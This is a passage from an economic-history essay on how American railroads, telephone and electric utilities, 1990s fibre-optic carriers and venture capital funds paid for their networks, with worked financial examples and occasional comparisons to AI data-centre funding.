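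Other bankers were not interested, so Cooke sold the bonds to ordinary savers. At the peak he employed 1,500 salespeople and supported 1,300 newspapers through advertising and direct payments, according to Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business* (2026), which retells the story from Liaquat Ahamed's book *1873*. An advertisement, *New 7-30 Gold Loan of the Northern Pacific Railroad Co*, describes the investment as "safe", "profitable" and "permanent". Cooke's brochure valued the land grant at $165 million to $550 million.

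Bond sales were still too slow. The Franco-Prussian War ended an attempt to sell the bonds in Europe, and at home there were well-founded rumours of waste. Cooke's firm lent the railroad more and more of its depositors' money to keep construction going. By June 1873 the track had reached Bismarck, in what is now North Dakota, but the line had little traffic. The firm closed on 18 September.

The Northern Pacific's bonds dropped from face value to about 11 cents on the dollar. Stocks overall fell 25%, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, according to Financial History (2023). Credit had been tightening since a crash in Vienna that year, so Cooke's failure set off the panic but was not its only cause.

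By early 1875 the company owed about $30 million, and interest at 7.3% came to $2.2 million a year. Since its founding it had earned a net $124,056, enough to cover about 20 days of interest. The directors had asked Congress to guarantee the interest on new bonds, offering the land grant and all net earnings in return. Congress never voted on the proposal, which resembles today's proposals for public backing of AI data centres.

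The bondholders therefore took over. In August 1875 their committee bought the railroad at auction for $100,000. They exchanged their bonds, plus interest up to 1878, for preferred stock (preference shares). This stock would pay 8% a year if the company earned enough, and holders could swap it at face value for some of the company's land. The old stockholders kept their common stock, although Daggett thought it represented so little real investment that they would have given it up rather than pay anything more.

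The new owners had no debts, but about 1,000 miles of the railroad were still unbuilt. To finish it, the company sold another $40 million of bonds to a syndicate of bankers from 1880 to 1883. Lenders supplied most of the money for the Northern Pacific, even though bonds made up less than a third of its capital when the line opened in September 1883. Most of the preferred stock had started as bonds, although the company sold some for cash, and the common stock had brought in very little.

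The land eventually paid for a large part of the construction, but by then the investors who had needed the money in 1873 had long since sold their holdings or accepted stock.

### The receiverships of the 1890s

The Northern Pacific failed again in August 1893. It now ran 5,432 miles of line and earned $11.4 million after operating costs, but its fixed charges, mostly interest and rent, were $14.3 million. In 1893 alone, courts took over railroads with more than 27,000 miles of line and almost $2 billion of stock and bonds. By 1897, railroad failures had affected nearly a quarter of the country's mileage.

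The United States had no permanent federal bankruptcy law until 1898, so judges improvised the equity receivership. A court appointed a receiver to run the railroad and suspend interest payments while its owners and creditors negotiated over who should take the losses. In more than 90% of cases between 1867 and 1897, the receivers included the existing managers. *Business Failure, Judicial Intervention, and Financial Innovation* (Tufano, 1997) explains how courts also let bankrupt railroads raise money to keep their trains running by issuing new debt that ranked ahead of all the old debt.

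Schiffman reports Tufano's finding that reorganisations in 57 receiverships from 1884 to 1899 reduced the principal of the bonds by 22% and the average interest rate from 5.78% to 4.72%. Annual interest on every $1,000 of old bonds therefore fell from about $58 to $37. Bondholders got something in return, since nearly half of the cut in principal came from replacing ordinary bonds with income bonds. These paid interest only when the company earned it and worked much like preferred stock.

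Reorganisers charged stockholders an assessment, a fee on each share they held, and those who refused to pay usually lost their stake. The assessment resembled a call on a British partly paid share, but it came after a bankruptcy. Across the 57 cases, assessments raised $96 million, of which stockholders supplied $87 million. Much of that cash went to pay off the debts of the receivership.

Stockholders who paid the assessment often did well. Daggett found that, in eight reorganisations from 1893 to 1898, those who paid and held on for six months earned an average annualised return of 107%. That return is measured from when prices were at their lowest and the economy was about to recover, so it leaves out the earlier losses of people who had bought before the crash. It also leaves out anyone who couldn't afford the assessment.

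The bondholders' mortgage was worth less than it had seemed. Track across an empty prairie has almost no value to anybody except a railroad, so bondholders could not get their money back by seizing it. The mortgage did, however, give them a strong position in the negotiations. Railroad investors as a whole had to wait until the end of the decade for a recovery. Between 1899 and 1906 the industry's gross earnings rose from $1.3 billion to $2.3 billion, and Daggett soon complained that the yards were overcrowded.

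### What the network was worth

The economist Robert Fogel tried to measure the railroads' value to the country in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He estimated how much more it would have cost to send the goods that railroads carried in 1890 by the next best route, using rivers, canals and wagons. He called this extra cost the social saving. For farm products it came to roughly 2.7% of national output, which surprised people who had thought railroads were indispensable. Fogel thought his method gave an upper limit, because without railroads people would have shipped fewer goods over long distances.

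The economists Donaldson and Hornbeck, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2013), used land prices instead. They mapped the railroads and waterways, calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and used the results to measure each county's "market access". In simplified form:

**market access of county c = sum over all other counties d of (population of d × τ^(−θ))**

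Here τ is a good's cost after shipping between c and d, divided by its cost at the origin, and θ measures how quickly trade declines as τ rises. If transport adds 50% to the cost of a good, τ is 1.5. If a new railroad cuts that addition to 20%, τ falls to 1.2 and, when θ is 4, the distant county counts for 2.4 times as much as before.

*Railroads and American Economic Growth* compares counties between 1870 and 1890, as the network grew. A 10% rise in market access accompanied a rise of about 11% in the value of farmland. Removing every railroad from the 1890 map and recalculating the routes lowers the estimated value of the country's farmland by 64%. Extra canals would have prevented 13% of that loss, and better country roads 20%. The paper's 2016 version puts the fall at 60%, equivalent to an annual loss of about 3% of national output. This is only slightly more than Fogel's figure, although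 the method allows a railroad in one county to affect all the others.

Both estimates concentrate on farming. Hornbeck and Rotemberg, in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* (2019), apply the market-access method to factories and get a far larger number. According to ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, they estimate that GDP would have been 25% lower in 1890 without railroads. The difference arises mainly because Fogel's upper limit assumes that labour and materials are equally useful wherever they are employed. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that factories were using too little of both, so an extra dollar spent on them would have produced more than a dollar of value. When a railroad allowed those factories to expand, the country gained much more than it saved on freight. The 25% therefore depends heavily on the gap between what labour and materials cost factories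 and the value they added, and county records from the 1860s and 1870s are a weak basis for measuring it.

Even the lower estimates imply large gains for people who had not paid for the track. When a railroad raised the value of a farmer's land, the farmer owed nothing to the railroad's bondholders. Land grants were meant to fix this by giving the railroad some of the land it was about to make valuable. But a railroad had to pay interest from the day it borrowed, and in the Northwest the settlers came years later.

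## Electricity and telephone networks, 1900–1935: shares sold to customers and savers

American telephone and electricity companies also had to build costly networks, but their funding was steadier than the railroads'. From about 1907, state commissions regulated their prices and treated them as monopolies, which made their profits fairly predictable. Ordinary savers bought their shares for more than twenty years. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which controlled most of the country's telephone system, relied mainly on shares. Samuel Insull's electric companies sold shares but also borrowed heavily, and their collapse in 1932 cost savers hundreds of millions of dollars.

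### AT&T's offers to its shareholders

Most utilities borrowed heavily, as the railroads had, but AT&T was an exception. Collier, Chandar and Miranti (2017), in *Marketing Shareholder Democracy in the Regions*, calculate that long-term debt financed only 8% of AT&T's $122 million of assets in 1900 and 28% of its $722 million in 1916. They think its managers feared that too much debt could disrupt telephone service in a crisis.

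AT&T sold most of its new shares through rights offerings, which let existing shareholders buy new shares at a fixed price. It made six between 1921 and 1930. Shareholders could buy one new share for every five or six they owned, for $100 whatever the market price.

Suppose the shares trade at $142 and AT&T offers one new share for every six. Someone with six shares, worth $852, pays $100 and has seven shares worth $952, or $136 each. The six old shares have lost $6 each, or $36 in total, but the new one is worth $36 more than it cost, so the holder comes out even. A holder who doesn't want to invest more can sell the six rights for about $36. A holder who neither buys the new share nor sells the rights loses that money. In 1924, shareholders let 14% of their rights lapse. AT&T wrote to them and advertised, and in 1926 the figure was 6%.

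The offers raised about $90 million in 1921, $154 million in 1926 and $257 million in 1930. Time reported that the 1926 offer took AT&T's outstanding stock past $1 billion. Even the 1930 offer equaled only about 0.3% of American GDP, although it came from a single company. Collier and colleagues put the total for all six offers at 8.5 million shares in one passage and 9.6 million in another, so AT&T raised between $850 million and $960 million.

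AT&T also sold convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares on agreed terms. The Morgan Library & Museum's *American Telephone & Telegraph convertible 4% bonds* lists the records of a syndicate that J. P. Morgan's bank formed for one such issue in 1906. The company has to repay the bonds unless its share price rises enough for holders to convert them. Between 1923 and 1931, AT&T issued about four million more shares, mainly through conversions and sales to employees, for about $617 million. Together with the rights offerings, this brought the total to roughly $1.5 billion, or about half the value of the telephone system's plant in 1930.

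AT&T paid a dividend of $9 a year on each share. Collier and colleagues argue that high share prices made it cheaper for the company to raise money by selling shares. This is true of the four million shares, which brought in an average of about $154 each, so the dividend cost AT&T 5.8% a year of the money raised. But in the rights offerings AT&T received $100 a share, so it paid 9% whatever the market price, though a high price made shareholders keen to accept the offers.

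### Telephone customers as shareholders

AT&T had 40,000 shareholders in 1910, 139,000 in 1920, about 400,000 in 1926 and 650,000 in 1935. Much of the later growth came from a sales campaign. Its 1921 share offering went badly, partly because the company had used up demand among its usual investors in the Northeast. That September AT&T set up a subsidiary, Bell Telephone Securities, to find shareholders elsewhere. The subsidiary's president, David Houston, had been Treasury Secretary and had helped sell Liberty Bonds, which financed the First World War. Telephone employees took customers' orders for a commission of about $1 each, and customers could pay in instalments.

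Most of these sales brought AT&T no new money. New York law required the company to offer new shares to its shareholders first, so the subsidiary bought existing shares on the stock exchange and resold them. From 1923 to 1926, its purchases for small investors and employees made up between 21% and 38% of daily trading in AT&T shares. This supported the price, and every new shareholder could buy new shares in the next rights offering. Sales of preferred stock in the regional telephone companies did raise money directly. In 1922, Southwestern Bell sold almost 122,000 preferred shares to 22,000 new investors, only 1,800 of whom bought through banks or brokers.

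The campaign also had a political purpose. AT&T's managers hoped that customers who owned shares would be less hostile to the company's monopoly and its requests for higher prices. But ownership was more concentrated than the advertisements implied. In 1926 the company's treasurer admitted that 18,000 of its 400,000 shareholders owned a majority of the stock.

Telephone revenue fell from just over $1 billion in 1930 to about $850 million in 1933, and the share price fell from a high of $310.25 in 1929 to a low of $70.23. AT&T still paid the $9 dividend. Russell points out in *Shareholders as PR Tools* that the company also cut its employees' hours and refused to lower its charges, so workers and customers bore part of the cost. At the low, before dividends, a shareholder who had paid $100 in the 1930 offering was down 30%, while an outsider who had paid the market price at the time, about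 $223, was down 69%.

### How regulation reassured savers

State commissions set prices on a cost-plus basis. In simplified form:

**allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × value of the network)**

Take a company with a network worth $200 million, an allowed return of 7% and $26 million a year of running costs, depreciation and taxes. It may charge its customers $40 million a year, which leaves $14 million for its lenders and shareholders. If it spends another $20 million on new lines and the commission approves, it may earn a further $1.4 million a year.

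A British railway shareholder in 1845 had no such protection, because Parliament might authorise a competing line the following year. Regulation also gave investors a reason to fund expansion, since the allowed profit grew with the network. It didn't guarantee that profit, because a commission couldn't make customers pay the prices it approved. The arrangement was fairly safe because people kept using electricity and telephones in bad times. During the Depression, American manufacturers' revenue fell by 63%, while electric companies' revenue fell by 6%.

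Samuel Insull was one of the main advocates of this system. He came from England to work as Thomas Edison's secretary and took over a small Chicago electricity company in 1892. *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005) describes how he cut the price of power from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour to 2.5 cents by 1909, using larger generators and keeping them busy all day. The industry greatly feared public ownership, and the number of town-owned power companies had risen from 400 in 1896 to more than 1,250 a decade later. In 1907 the industry's trade association accepted Insull's view that state regulation was better than public ownership, and within a few years more than thirty states had passed laws to regulate utilities.

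### Insull's holding companies

Insull also wanted his customers to own shares. His publicity chief said that the number of people in Illinois who owned utility securities rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 in 1921. Most of the stock Insull's companies sold to the public was preferred stock, which carried no vote. His bankers, Halsey, Stuart & Co., also sold bonds to small savers, through salesmen who told them their money was safe if the light was shining.

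The operating companies, which owned the power stations and wires, sold their own bonds and shares. Insull put them under holding companies, whose main assets were shares in other companies. He founded the first large one, Middle West Utilities, in 1912, and by the mid-1920s it served 32 states. A holding company could help with construction because it could borrow more cheaply than a small-town power company and had better engineers. But the states regulated only the operating companies, so nobody limited how much the holding companies borrowed.

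A simplified example with three layers, in millions of dollars, shows how this worked. Each company raises three-quarters of its money from bonds and non-voting preferred stock, and the rest from common stock with votes:

- The operating company has 1,600 of plant, paid for with 1,200 of bonds and preferred stock and 400 of common stock.
- The middle company buys all 400 of that common stock, using 300 from bonds and preferred stock and 100 from its own common stock.
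- The top company buys that 100, using 75 from bonds and preferred stock and 25 from its own common stock.

Anyone who owns slightly more than half of the last 25, a stake of about 12.5, controls all three companies and their 1,600 of plant. That stake is less than 1% of the plant's value. Insull's actual stake was a larger percentage. Cudahy and Henderson cite an estimate that he controlled at least $500 million of assets in 1930 with about $27 million.

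Now suppose that all the bonds and preferred stock pay 6%, and that running costs stay the same when revenue falls:

| | Normal year | Revenue down 6% | Revenue down 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operating company's revenue | 280 | 263.2 | 252 |
| minus running costs | 168 | 168 | 168 |
| minus its interest and preferred dividends | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| **Left for the middle company** | **40** | **23.2** | **12** |
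| minus its interest and preferred dividends | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| **Left for the top company** | **22** | **5.2** | **0 (6 short)** |
| minus its interest and preferred dividends | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Left for the top company's shareholders** | **17.5** | **0.7** | **0 (4.5 short)** |

A 6% fall in revenue reduces the operating company's earnings, before interest and preferred dividends, by 15%, and the income of the shareholders at the top by 96%. A 6% rise would nearly double that income. If revenue falls by 10%, the two holding companies can't meet their obligations, although the operating company still pays its own bondholders and preferred stockholders in full. Savers who own the operating company's securities therefore have something close to what the salesmen described, while the shareholders at the top are betting that revenue won't fall.

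Insull was willing to make that bet. In the late 1920s he told *Forbes* that a slump disastrous for electric companies was "practically inconceivable".

### The collapse of 1932 and the 1935 Act

Insull added the riskiest layers to keep control, after discovering in 1928 that the Cleveland financier Cyrus Eaton had been secretly buying shares in his companies. He set up Insull Utility Investments and then, in September 1929, Corporation Securities. Both sold bonds and preferred stock to the public to buy shares in companies that Insull already ran. In 1930 he agreed to buy out Eaton for $56 million. Chicago's banks couldn't lend him the whole sum, so he borrowed $20 million in New York and offered shares in the two new companies as security.

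After the 1929 crash Insull also promised President Hoover to spend an extra $200 million on construction, and borrowed much of the money. His two top companies now sat above six layers of other companies. By mid-1931 revenue had fallen slightly, and interest and preferred dividends were absorbing any extra money the operating companies earned. Insull's companies were still making those payments, but he was struggling to find cash for his New York lenders. Share prices fell sharply again after Britain left the gold standard that September, and by December Insull had pledged everything the two companies owned to the banks. Middle West went into receivership in April 1932, and he resigned in June. Prosecutors later tried him three times, for fraud, embezzlement and illegal transfers of assets, but failed to convict him.

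Insull's companies had about 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders. The historian Arthur Taylor, cited by Cudahy and Henderson, found that the public held $2.65 billion of Insull securities in 1932 and had lost $638 million of it, or 24%, by the time the last reorganisation was complete in 1946. Accounts of the collapse often imply that investors lost everything. Almost all the losses were in the holding companies and investment trusts, as in the example, which suggests that regulation had worked for the investors it covered.

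Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935. A clause that became known as the "death sentence" allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission, the new federal regulator of financial markets, to break up the sprawling utility groups. Three of them, including Insull's, had controlled about half of the country's generating capacity. The Commission eventually split them into about 45 regional, state and local companies, while the power stations kept running.

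### What the new shares paid for

AT&T is good evidence for the first phase of Levine's story, but it was not typical of the American stock market. The historian Mary O'Sullivan argues in *Dividends of Development* that for decades after the Civil War this market was only narrowly connected to the rest of the economy, because railroad securities dominated it. Most industrial companies could pay for their factories out of profits. They issued shares more often for mergers than for long-term investment, according to Moen's (2018) *EH.Net Review of O'Sullivan, Dividends of Development*.

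The market grew quickly after the First World War. The number of stocks traded on American exchanges rose from 1,340 in 1915 to 2,659 in 1930, by O'Sullivan's count, reported in Financial History (2019). O'Sullivan's *The Expansion of the U.S. Stock Market, 1885–1930* (2007) concludes that some of the new shares paid for young companies to expand, but that established companies' mergers and acquisitions were especially important. Companies also used money from rights offerings to repay debts and buy other businesses, as well as to install equipment, according to *The work of the Stock Exchange*, a contemporary handbook by J. Edward Meeker.

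O'Sullivan's findings support Lazonick's view of manufacturing, but not of telephones. AT&T exchanged some of its shares for those held by minority investors in its subsidiaries, but in the 1920s it acquired only about 62,000 subsidiary shares this way, while selling millions of its own shares for cash.

Electricity falls in between. Generating capacity nearly doubled between 1922 and 1930, from 22 million to 43 million kilowatts, so a great deal of money went into plant. But from 1922 to 1927 the number of operating companies fell from 6,355 to 4,409 as holding companies bought them up. When a holding company bought a town's power station, the cash went to the previous owner, although the buyer might then spend more on connecting it to a larger network. The money that savers put into Insull's two top companies mostly bought control of existing businesses and added little or no generating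 capacity.

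## Fibre-optic networks, 1996–2002: borrowed money and loans from suppliers

American telephone companies were regulated monopolies for most of the 20th century. In the late 1990s, after Congress opened the industry to competition, new companies (carriers) raced to lay fibre-optic cable, which carries data as light through strands of glass. Many were bankrupt by 2002. Investors had valued the new carriers' shares very highly, but the carriers depended heavily on bonds, bank loans and, in some cases, loans from their equipment suppliers.

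### An open market and a bad forecast

Before 1996, a state typically gave one company, often a former AT&T subsidiary, the exclusive right to provide local telephone service in an area. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 stopped states from keeping competitors out and required the established companies to cooperate with new competitors. It also gave the established companies a way into the long-distance business.

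Competition removed the protection that had reassured AT&T's shareholders. No commission set a new carrier's prices, and a rival could build along the same route. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and attribute it to changes in regulation and technology, which also made the industry's future very hard to forecast.

The most influential forecast was that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. In a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) traced one version to an April 1998 US Commerce Department paper. The paper cited an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest operators of long-distance internet lines, that traffic doubled every 100 days. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, repeated a similar figure in a book in 2000. The claim therefore seemed to come from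 a company in a position to know, and officials vouched for it.

Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T's research laboratories before he studied the Railway Mania, found no hard data behind the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In *Internet growth* he put the actual growth rate at about 100% a year, which was still unprecedented. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold. A network built for three years of the faster growth would be more than 99% empty if traffic grew at the slower rate.

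Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, failed even though it had correctly assumed that traffic would double every year. It wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get the special fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Several rivals, encouraged by the higher forecast, obtained all three. Equipment makers were also finding ways to send more wavelengths of light down each strand, so the capacity of existing cables kept growing and prices fell.

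### How Global Crossing paid for its network

Global Crossing was founded in Bermuda in 1997 and went public the following year. At the end of 1998 it had $1.07 billion of long-term debt, $483 million of preferred stock and $774 million of common shareholders' equity, so common stock accounted for about a third of its capital.

A year later the proportion seems to have risen sharply. Global Crossing's *Amendment No. 1 on Form 10-Q/A* (2000) records $4.9 billion of debt, $2.1 billion of preferred stock and $9.2 billion of common equity, so common equity was 57% of the total. But most of that equity came from the takeover of Frontier, a large American telephone company, in September 1999. Global Crossing gave Frontier's shareholders new shares of its own in exchange for the company, so the shares went onto the balance sheet without bringing in cash, as with much American railroad stock.

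The cash accounts are more useful. Global Crossing's *Form 10-K* (2003), its annual report for 2002, contains enough detail to apply the accounting identity to its last two years of heavy construction:

| $ million | 2000 | 2001 | Both years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common shares sold | 785 | 0 | 785 |
| plus preferred shares sold | 1,112 | 0 | 1,112 |
| plus net borrowing | 1,338 | 386 | 1,724 |
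| plus sale of Frontier's local telephone business | 0 | 3,369 | 3,369 |
| plus cash taken from reserves | 846 | 159 | 1,005 |
| plus other items | −85 | 164 | 79 |
| minus cash lost in operations | 437 | 1,224 | 1,661 |
| minus preferred dividends | 193 | 211 | 404 |
| **Capital expenditure** | **3,366** | **2,643** | **6,009** |

Of the $3.6 billion that investors and lenders supplied, 22% came from common shares, 31% from preferred shares and 48% from borrowing. The figures leave out most of the financing of Global Crossing's Asian subsidiary, which held its own IPO in October 2000.

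One issue of Global Crossing preferred shares, from late 1999, paid 6⅜% a year on each $100 share. Holders could exchange each share for 2.2222 common shares, which would be worth more than $100 only if the common stock rose above $45. On 15 May 2000 it closed at $33.75, so the 2.2222 shares were worth $75. Investment banks had resold the issue to large investors. The holders named in Global Crossing's *Post-Effective Amendment No. 1 to Form S-3* (2000) include the Arkansas teachers' pension fund, Boston's Museum of Fine Arts and a health fund for Hollywood writers.

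Global Crossing's stock market value peaked at almost $50 billion. Its sales of common stock in 2000, including shares sold to staff under options, raised less than 2% of that. The high share price helped much more through the takeover of Frontier, which Global Crossing bought with shares. It later sold Frontier's local telephone business to Citizens Communications for $3.4 billion in cash, equal to more than half of Global Crossing's capital expenditure in 2000 and 2001. Citizens provided the cash, but Global Crossing could hardly have bought Frontier without its high share price.

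Not all the borrowed money went into building cables either. In 1999 the company spent about $2.5 billion in cash on two existing businesses, a cable-laying fleet and a British fibre network. Others had built much of the network it advertised. In 2000 it announced 101,000 route miles. At the end of 2002, excluding Asia, it had about 39,000 miles of mainly undersea cable and 14,000 miles in western Europe, most of it in cable the company owned. It had another 19,000 miles in North America, mostly through rights to use other carriers' fibre, and it leased most of its 5,600 miles in Britain.

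In November 2000 Global Crossing (2000) announced that it had finished financing its network. This depended on finding customers, and its finance chief, quoted in eWeek's *Global Crossing* (2001), said that about half of that year's revenue came from selling network capacity to other carriers.

Some of those carriers were selling capacity back. If two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity, neither gains any cash, but each can record $100 million coming in from customers and $100 million going out as investment. Global Crossing first reported that its operations had generated $418 million in the first nine months of 2001. After it removed these exchanges, the figure was a loss of $362 million. The original accounts had made the business appear to be paying for part of its own construction.

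### Lucent's loans to its customers

Equipment makers lent money to carriers that could not otherwise afford their products. Lucent, AT&T's former manufacturing arm, was the most aggressive lender in a group that included Nortel and Motorola, according to Tech Monitor. In 1999 Lucent gave Jato Communications, a Denver start-up, a $50 million line of credit. eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* reports that Jato used it to buy virtually all of its network equipment, some of which Lucent made. Global Crossing, Microsoft and others then invested in Jato, which had revenue of $44,000 that year and lost more than $7 million. Jato withdrew a planned IPO after the market fell in April 2000, and Lucent lost heavily.

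A supplier's accounts could look healthy for as long as such a customer survived. Suppose Lucent makes equipment for 70, sells it for 100 and lends the carrier the whole price. Lucent records 100 of revenue and a profit of 30. It has actually spent 70 and received nothing except the carrier's promise to pay. If the carrier defaults two years later and Lucent recovers 20, the results are as follows, leaving out interest:

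| | Year of the sale | Year of the default | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Profit | 30 | −80 | −50 |
| Cash | −70 | 20 | −50 |

Lucent had a strong reason to keep lending, because investors liked its double-digit revenue growth. Treasury & Risk (2002) reports that the sales team ignored the finance department's warnings about customers' credit. Lucent used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last quarter of 2000.

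The largest dispute was with Winstar, which provided high-speed connections by radio rather than fibre. Lucent had agreed to provide up to $2 billion in financing and had lent it more than $700 million. Such agreements usually released the money in stages as the carrier met targets, but the targets were often vague, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. On 30 March 2001 Lucent withheld a payment of more than $90 million that Winstar believed it was owed. Winstar defaulted on several loans, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, RCR Wireless reported. Lucent replied that Winstar was the one that owed money.

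This shows that a supplier's credit line can disappear when the supplier itself is in trouble, a risk the carrier avoids with a bond issue because it receives all the cash at the start. Lucent then needed to raise money to keep going, and had secured $6.5 billion of new financing in February 2001.

Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 financial year and another $1.3 billion in 2002, mostly for promises and loans it had made in earlier years. It got back a net $223 million in 2003. The total includes some ordinary unpaid bills, but it roughly shows what the lending cost. In effect, Lucent's shareholders and lenders had been funding the carriers, though most of them probably didn't realise it.

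Lending to customers was legal, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Lucent with a $1.1 billion accounting fraud, and the company settled. The case included a $125 million sale of software to Winstar, which Lucent had improperly recorded at the end of its 2000 financial year. The SEC (2005) alleges that a Winstar officer signed a document disguising the timing of a side agreement. Lucent's loans to customers are now often compared to chip makers' investments in AI developers.

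### What creditors recovered

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002. News reports put its debts at $12.4 billion, but that figure probably includes all its liabilities. It had borrowed $6.6 billion, about $2.2 billion from banks and $4.4 billion through bonds.

Hong Kong's Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore Technologies Telemedia first offered $750 million for a majority stake. The creditors held out for more, but in August 2002 they had to accept $250 million for 61.5% of the company. Hutchison later withdrew because the American government would not approve its involvement, so Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought the whole stake. The price implied that all the shares of the reorganised company, free of most of its earlier debts, were worth about $407 million, less than 1% of the company's peak market value.

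The banks received $489 million in cash and 6% of the new shares. At the Singaporean company's price, that came to about 23 cents for each dollar they had lent. Bondholders and other unsecured creditors shared $31 million and 32.5% of the shares, together worth about $163 million. Even if the bondholders had received all of it, they would have recovered less than 4 cents on the dollar. Common and preferred shareholders lost everything.

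Railroad bondholders in the 1890s did far better. The Northern Pacific was still earning money before interest when it failed, whereas Global Crossing's running costs in 2001 exceeded its revenue by about $570 million, before any interest, depreciation or restructuring costs. Cancelling its debt could not make Global Crossing profitable, and it had to cut nearly half its staff.

Others bought networks cheaply too. A group led by China Netcom acquired most of the Asian subsidiary's assets, including an undersea network around East Asia. Level 3, another builder of fibre networks, paid $60 million in net cash for the network business of Genuity, a bankrupt internet carrier, according to Converge Digest. Level 3 had survived, but it still owed about $6.2 billion in early 2003 and had to compete with carriers that could charge less because they had shed their debts in bankruptcy.

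Noam (2006) puts the industry's accumulated debt at over $1 trillion worldwide and the fall in its share values at $4 trillion. Most of the $4 trillion was a fall in the price of existing shares, not money shareholders had put into networks.

### How much fibre was unused?

There was certainly a glut of fibre. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) concluded that the capacity already built or under construction greatly exceeded traffic. Popular accounts of the crash often say that less than 5% of the new fibre was "lit", or in use, but a single percentage is hard to interpret because it can refer to two different things.

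If a carrier has lit eight of the 96 strands in a cable, about 8% of the fibre is lit. If each strand could carry 40 wavelengths and the carrier has installed equipment for only four on each lit strand, it is using less than 1% of the cable's potential capacity. Neither figure is a good measure of wasted money, because digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to the cable in it. A sensible builder therefore installs spare strands and can wait to buy most of the equipment until customers appear.

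Global Crossing's internet network carried about 66 gigabits per second of voice and data, according to its annual report for 2002. A single wavelength on its main cables could carry 10 gigabits per second, so seven wavelengths had enough capacity for all of this traffic. This comparison overstates the unused capacity, because the traffic was spread over many routes and the company also sold private lines and capacity to other carriers. Still, the surplus was large enough to nearly stop new construction at sea. The cable-laying revenue of Global Crossing's marine subsidiary, the largest company in that business, fell from $364 million in 2001 to $68 million in 2002.

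How long a glut lasts depends mostly on how fast demand grows. If traffic doubles every year, a network that is 5% full will fill up in a little over four years, and one that is 1% full in under seven. Demand caught up at different times on different routes, and better equipment kept raising the capacity of the old cables. Noam says the industry stabilised in 2004, although that date reflects its finances more than how full the cables were.

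Even four years was too long for the original investors to wait, because Global Crossing's interest bill was $506 million in 2001, more than its cables could earn until traffic grew. The new owner could afford to wait because it had paid so little.

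## Venture capital and the shrinking stock market, 1946–2024

In the second phase of Levine's story, young companies raise what little capital they need privately and older ones buy back their shares. American figures since 1984 fit this well. But new shares were already a minor net source of money for American companies in the 1950s, when steelworks and car plants dominated the economy. And the venture capital funds that paid for much of the software industry did badly when they backed companies that needed factories.

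### From a listed company to private partnerships

The first well-known venture capital firm raised its money by selling shares to the public. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Georges Doriot, a Harvard business professor, and several others founded American Research and Development (ARD) in Boston in 1946. They wanted to back young technology companies that banks would not lend to, and raised about $3.5 million. In *The Venture Capital Revolution* (2001), the economists Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner report that almost half of ARD's profits over 26 years came from its 1957 investment of $70,000 in the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. That stake grew to $355 million.

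A listed company was poorly suited to holding such investments. ARD's shares often traded below the value of the stakes it owned, so issuing more shares would have left existing shareholders worse off. In 1958 the Californian firm Draper, Gaither & Anderson set up the first venture fund structured as a limited partnership, a form that later became standard. In this arrangement, outside investors commit money for a fixed number of years and can lose no more than they committed, while the managers choose the companies.

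Pension funds stayed away from venture capital at first. A 1974 law required their managers to invest prudently, and many took that to rule out start-ups. In 1979 the Department of Labor made clear that a risky investment could be prudent as part of a diversified portfolio. According to Gompers and Lerner, investors put $424 million into new venture funds in 1978, and pension funds supplied 15% of it. In 1986 the total was more than $4 billion, and pension funds supplied over half. The new rule probably wasn't the only cause, since Congress had also cut the tax on capital gains in 1978.

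From the 1980s, many American workers invested in start-ups through their pensions, usually without knowing it, unlike the small shareholders AT&T had recruited individually.

### What a $500 million fund can afford

A typical venture capital fund lasts ten years, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). Its managers ask investors for money as they need it, much as a railway made calls on its shares. They back ten to twenty start-ups in the first five years and spend the other five selling the stakes to larger companies or through IPOs. Each start-up gets its money in rounds. The first is often $1 million or less, the next few are around $10 million each, and a late one can exceed $100 million. The managers typically charge 2% a year of the money investors have committed and keep 20% of the profits.

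Most of the start-ups fail, so one or two have to make up for all the rest. Take a fund with commitments of $500 million that charges the full fee for ten years, puts $25 million into each of 16 companies and hopes to double its investors' money:

| | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Committed by investors | 500 |
| minus ten years of fees | 100 |
| **Invested in 16 companies** | **400** |
| Proceeds from ten failures | 0 |
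| plus proceeds from four companies that break even | 100 |
| plus proceeds needed from two winners | 1,025 |
| minus the managers' 20% of the 625 profit | 125 |
| **Returned to investors** | **1,000** |

The two winners cost the fund $50 million, so each has to return about 20 times what the fund paid for it. Doubling the money is not an especially ambitious goal, since it amounts to 10 to 12% a year if the average dollar spends six or seven years in the fund.

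If the fund may also put at most a tenth of its commitments into one company, so that a single failure can't ruin it, its limit is $50 million. A $10 billion project, such as a large data centre, would need the maximum from 200 funds of this size, which together would have to raise $100 billion. To do as well as the winners in the table, the project would have to bring its owners about $205 billion within a decade.

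A project with little risk of failure wouldn't need to do nearly so well. But investors can fund such a project more cheaply by buying its bonds or shares themselves, without giving a venture manager 2% a year and a fifth of the profits. AT&T's shareholders were content with 9% a year. At that rate, $10 billion grows to less than $24 billion in ten years, which is too little for a fund that expects most of its investments to fail.

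### Why software suited the funds

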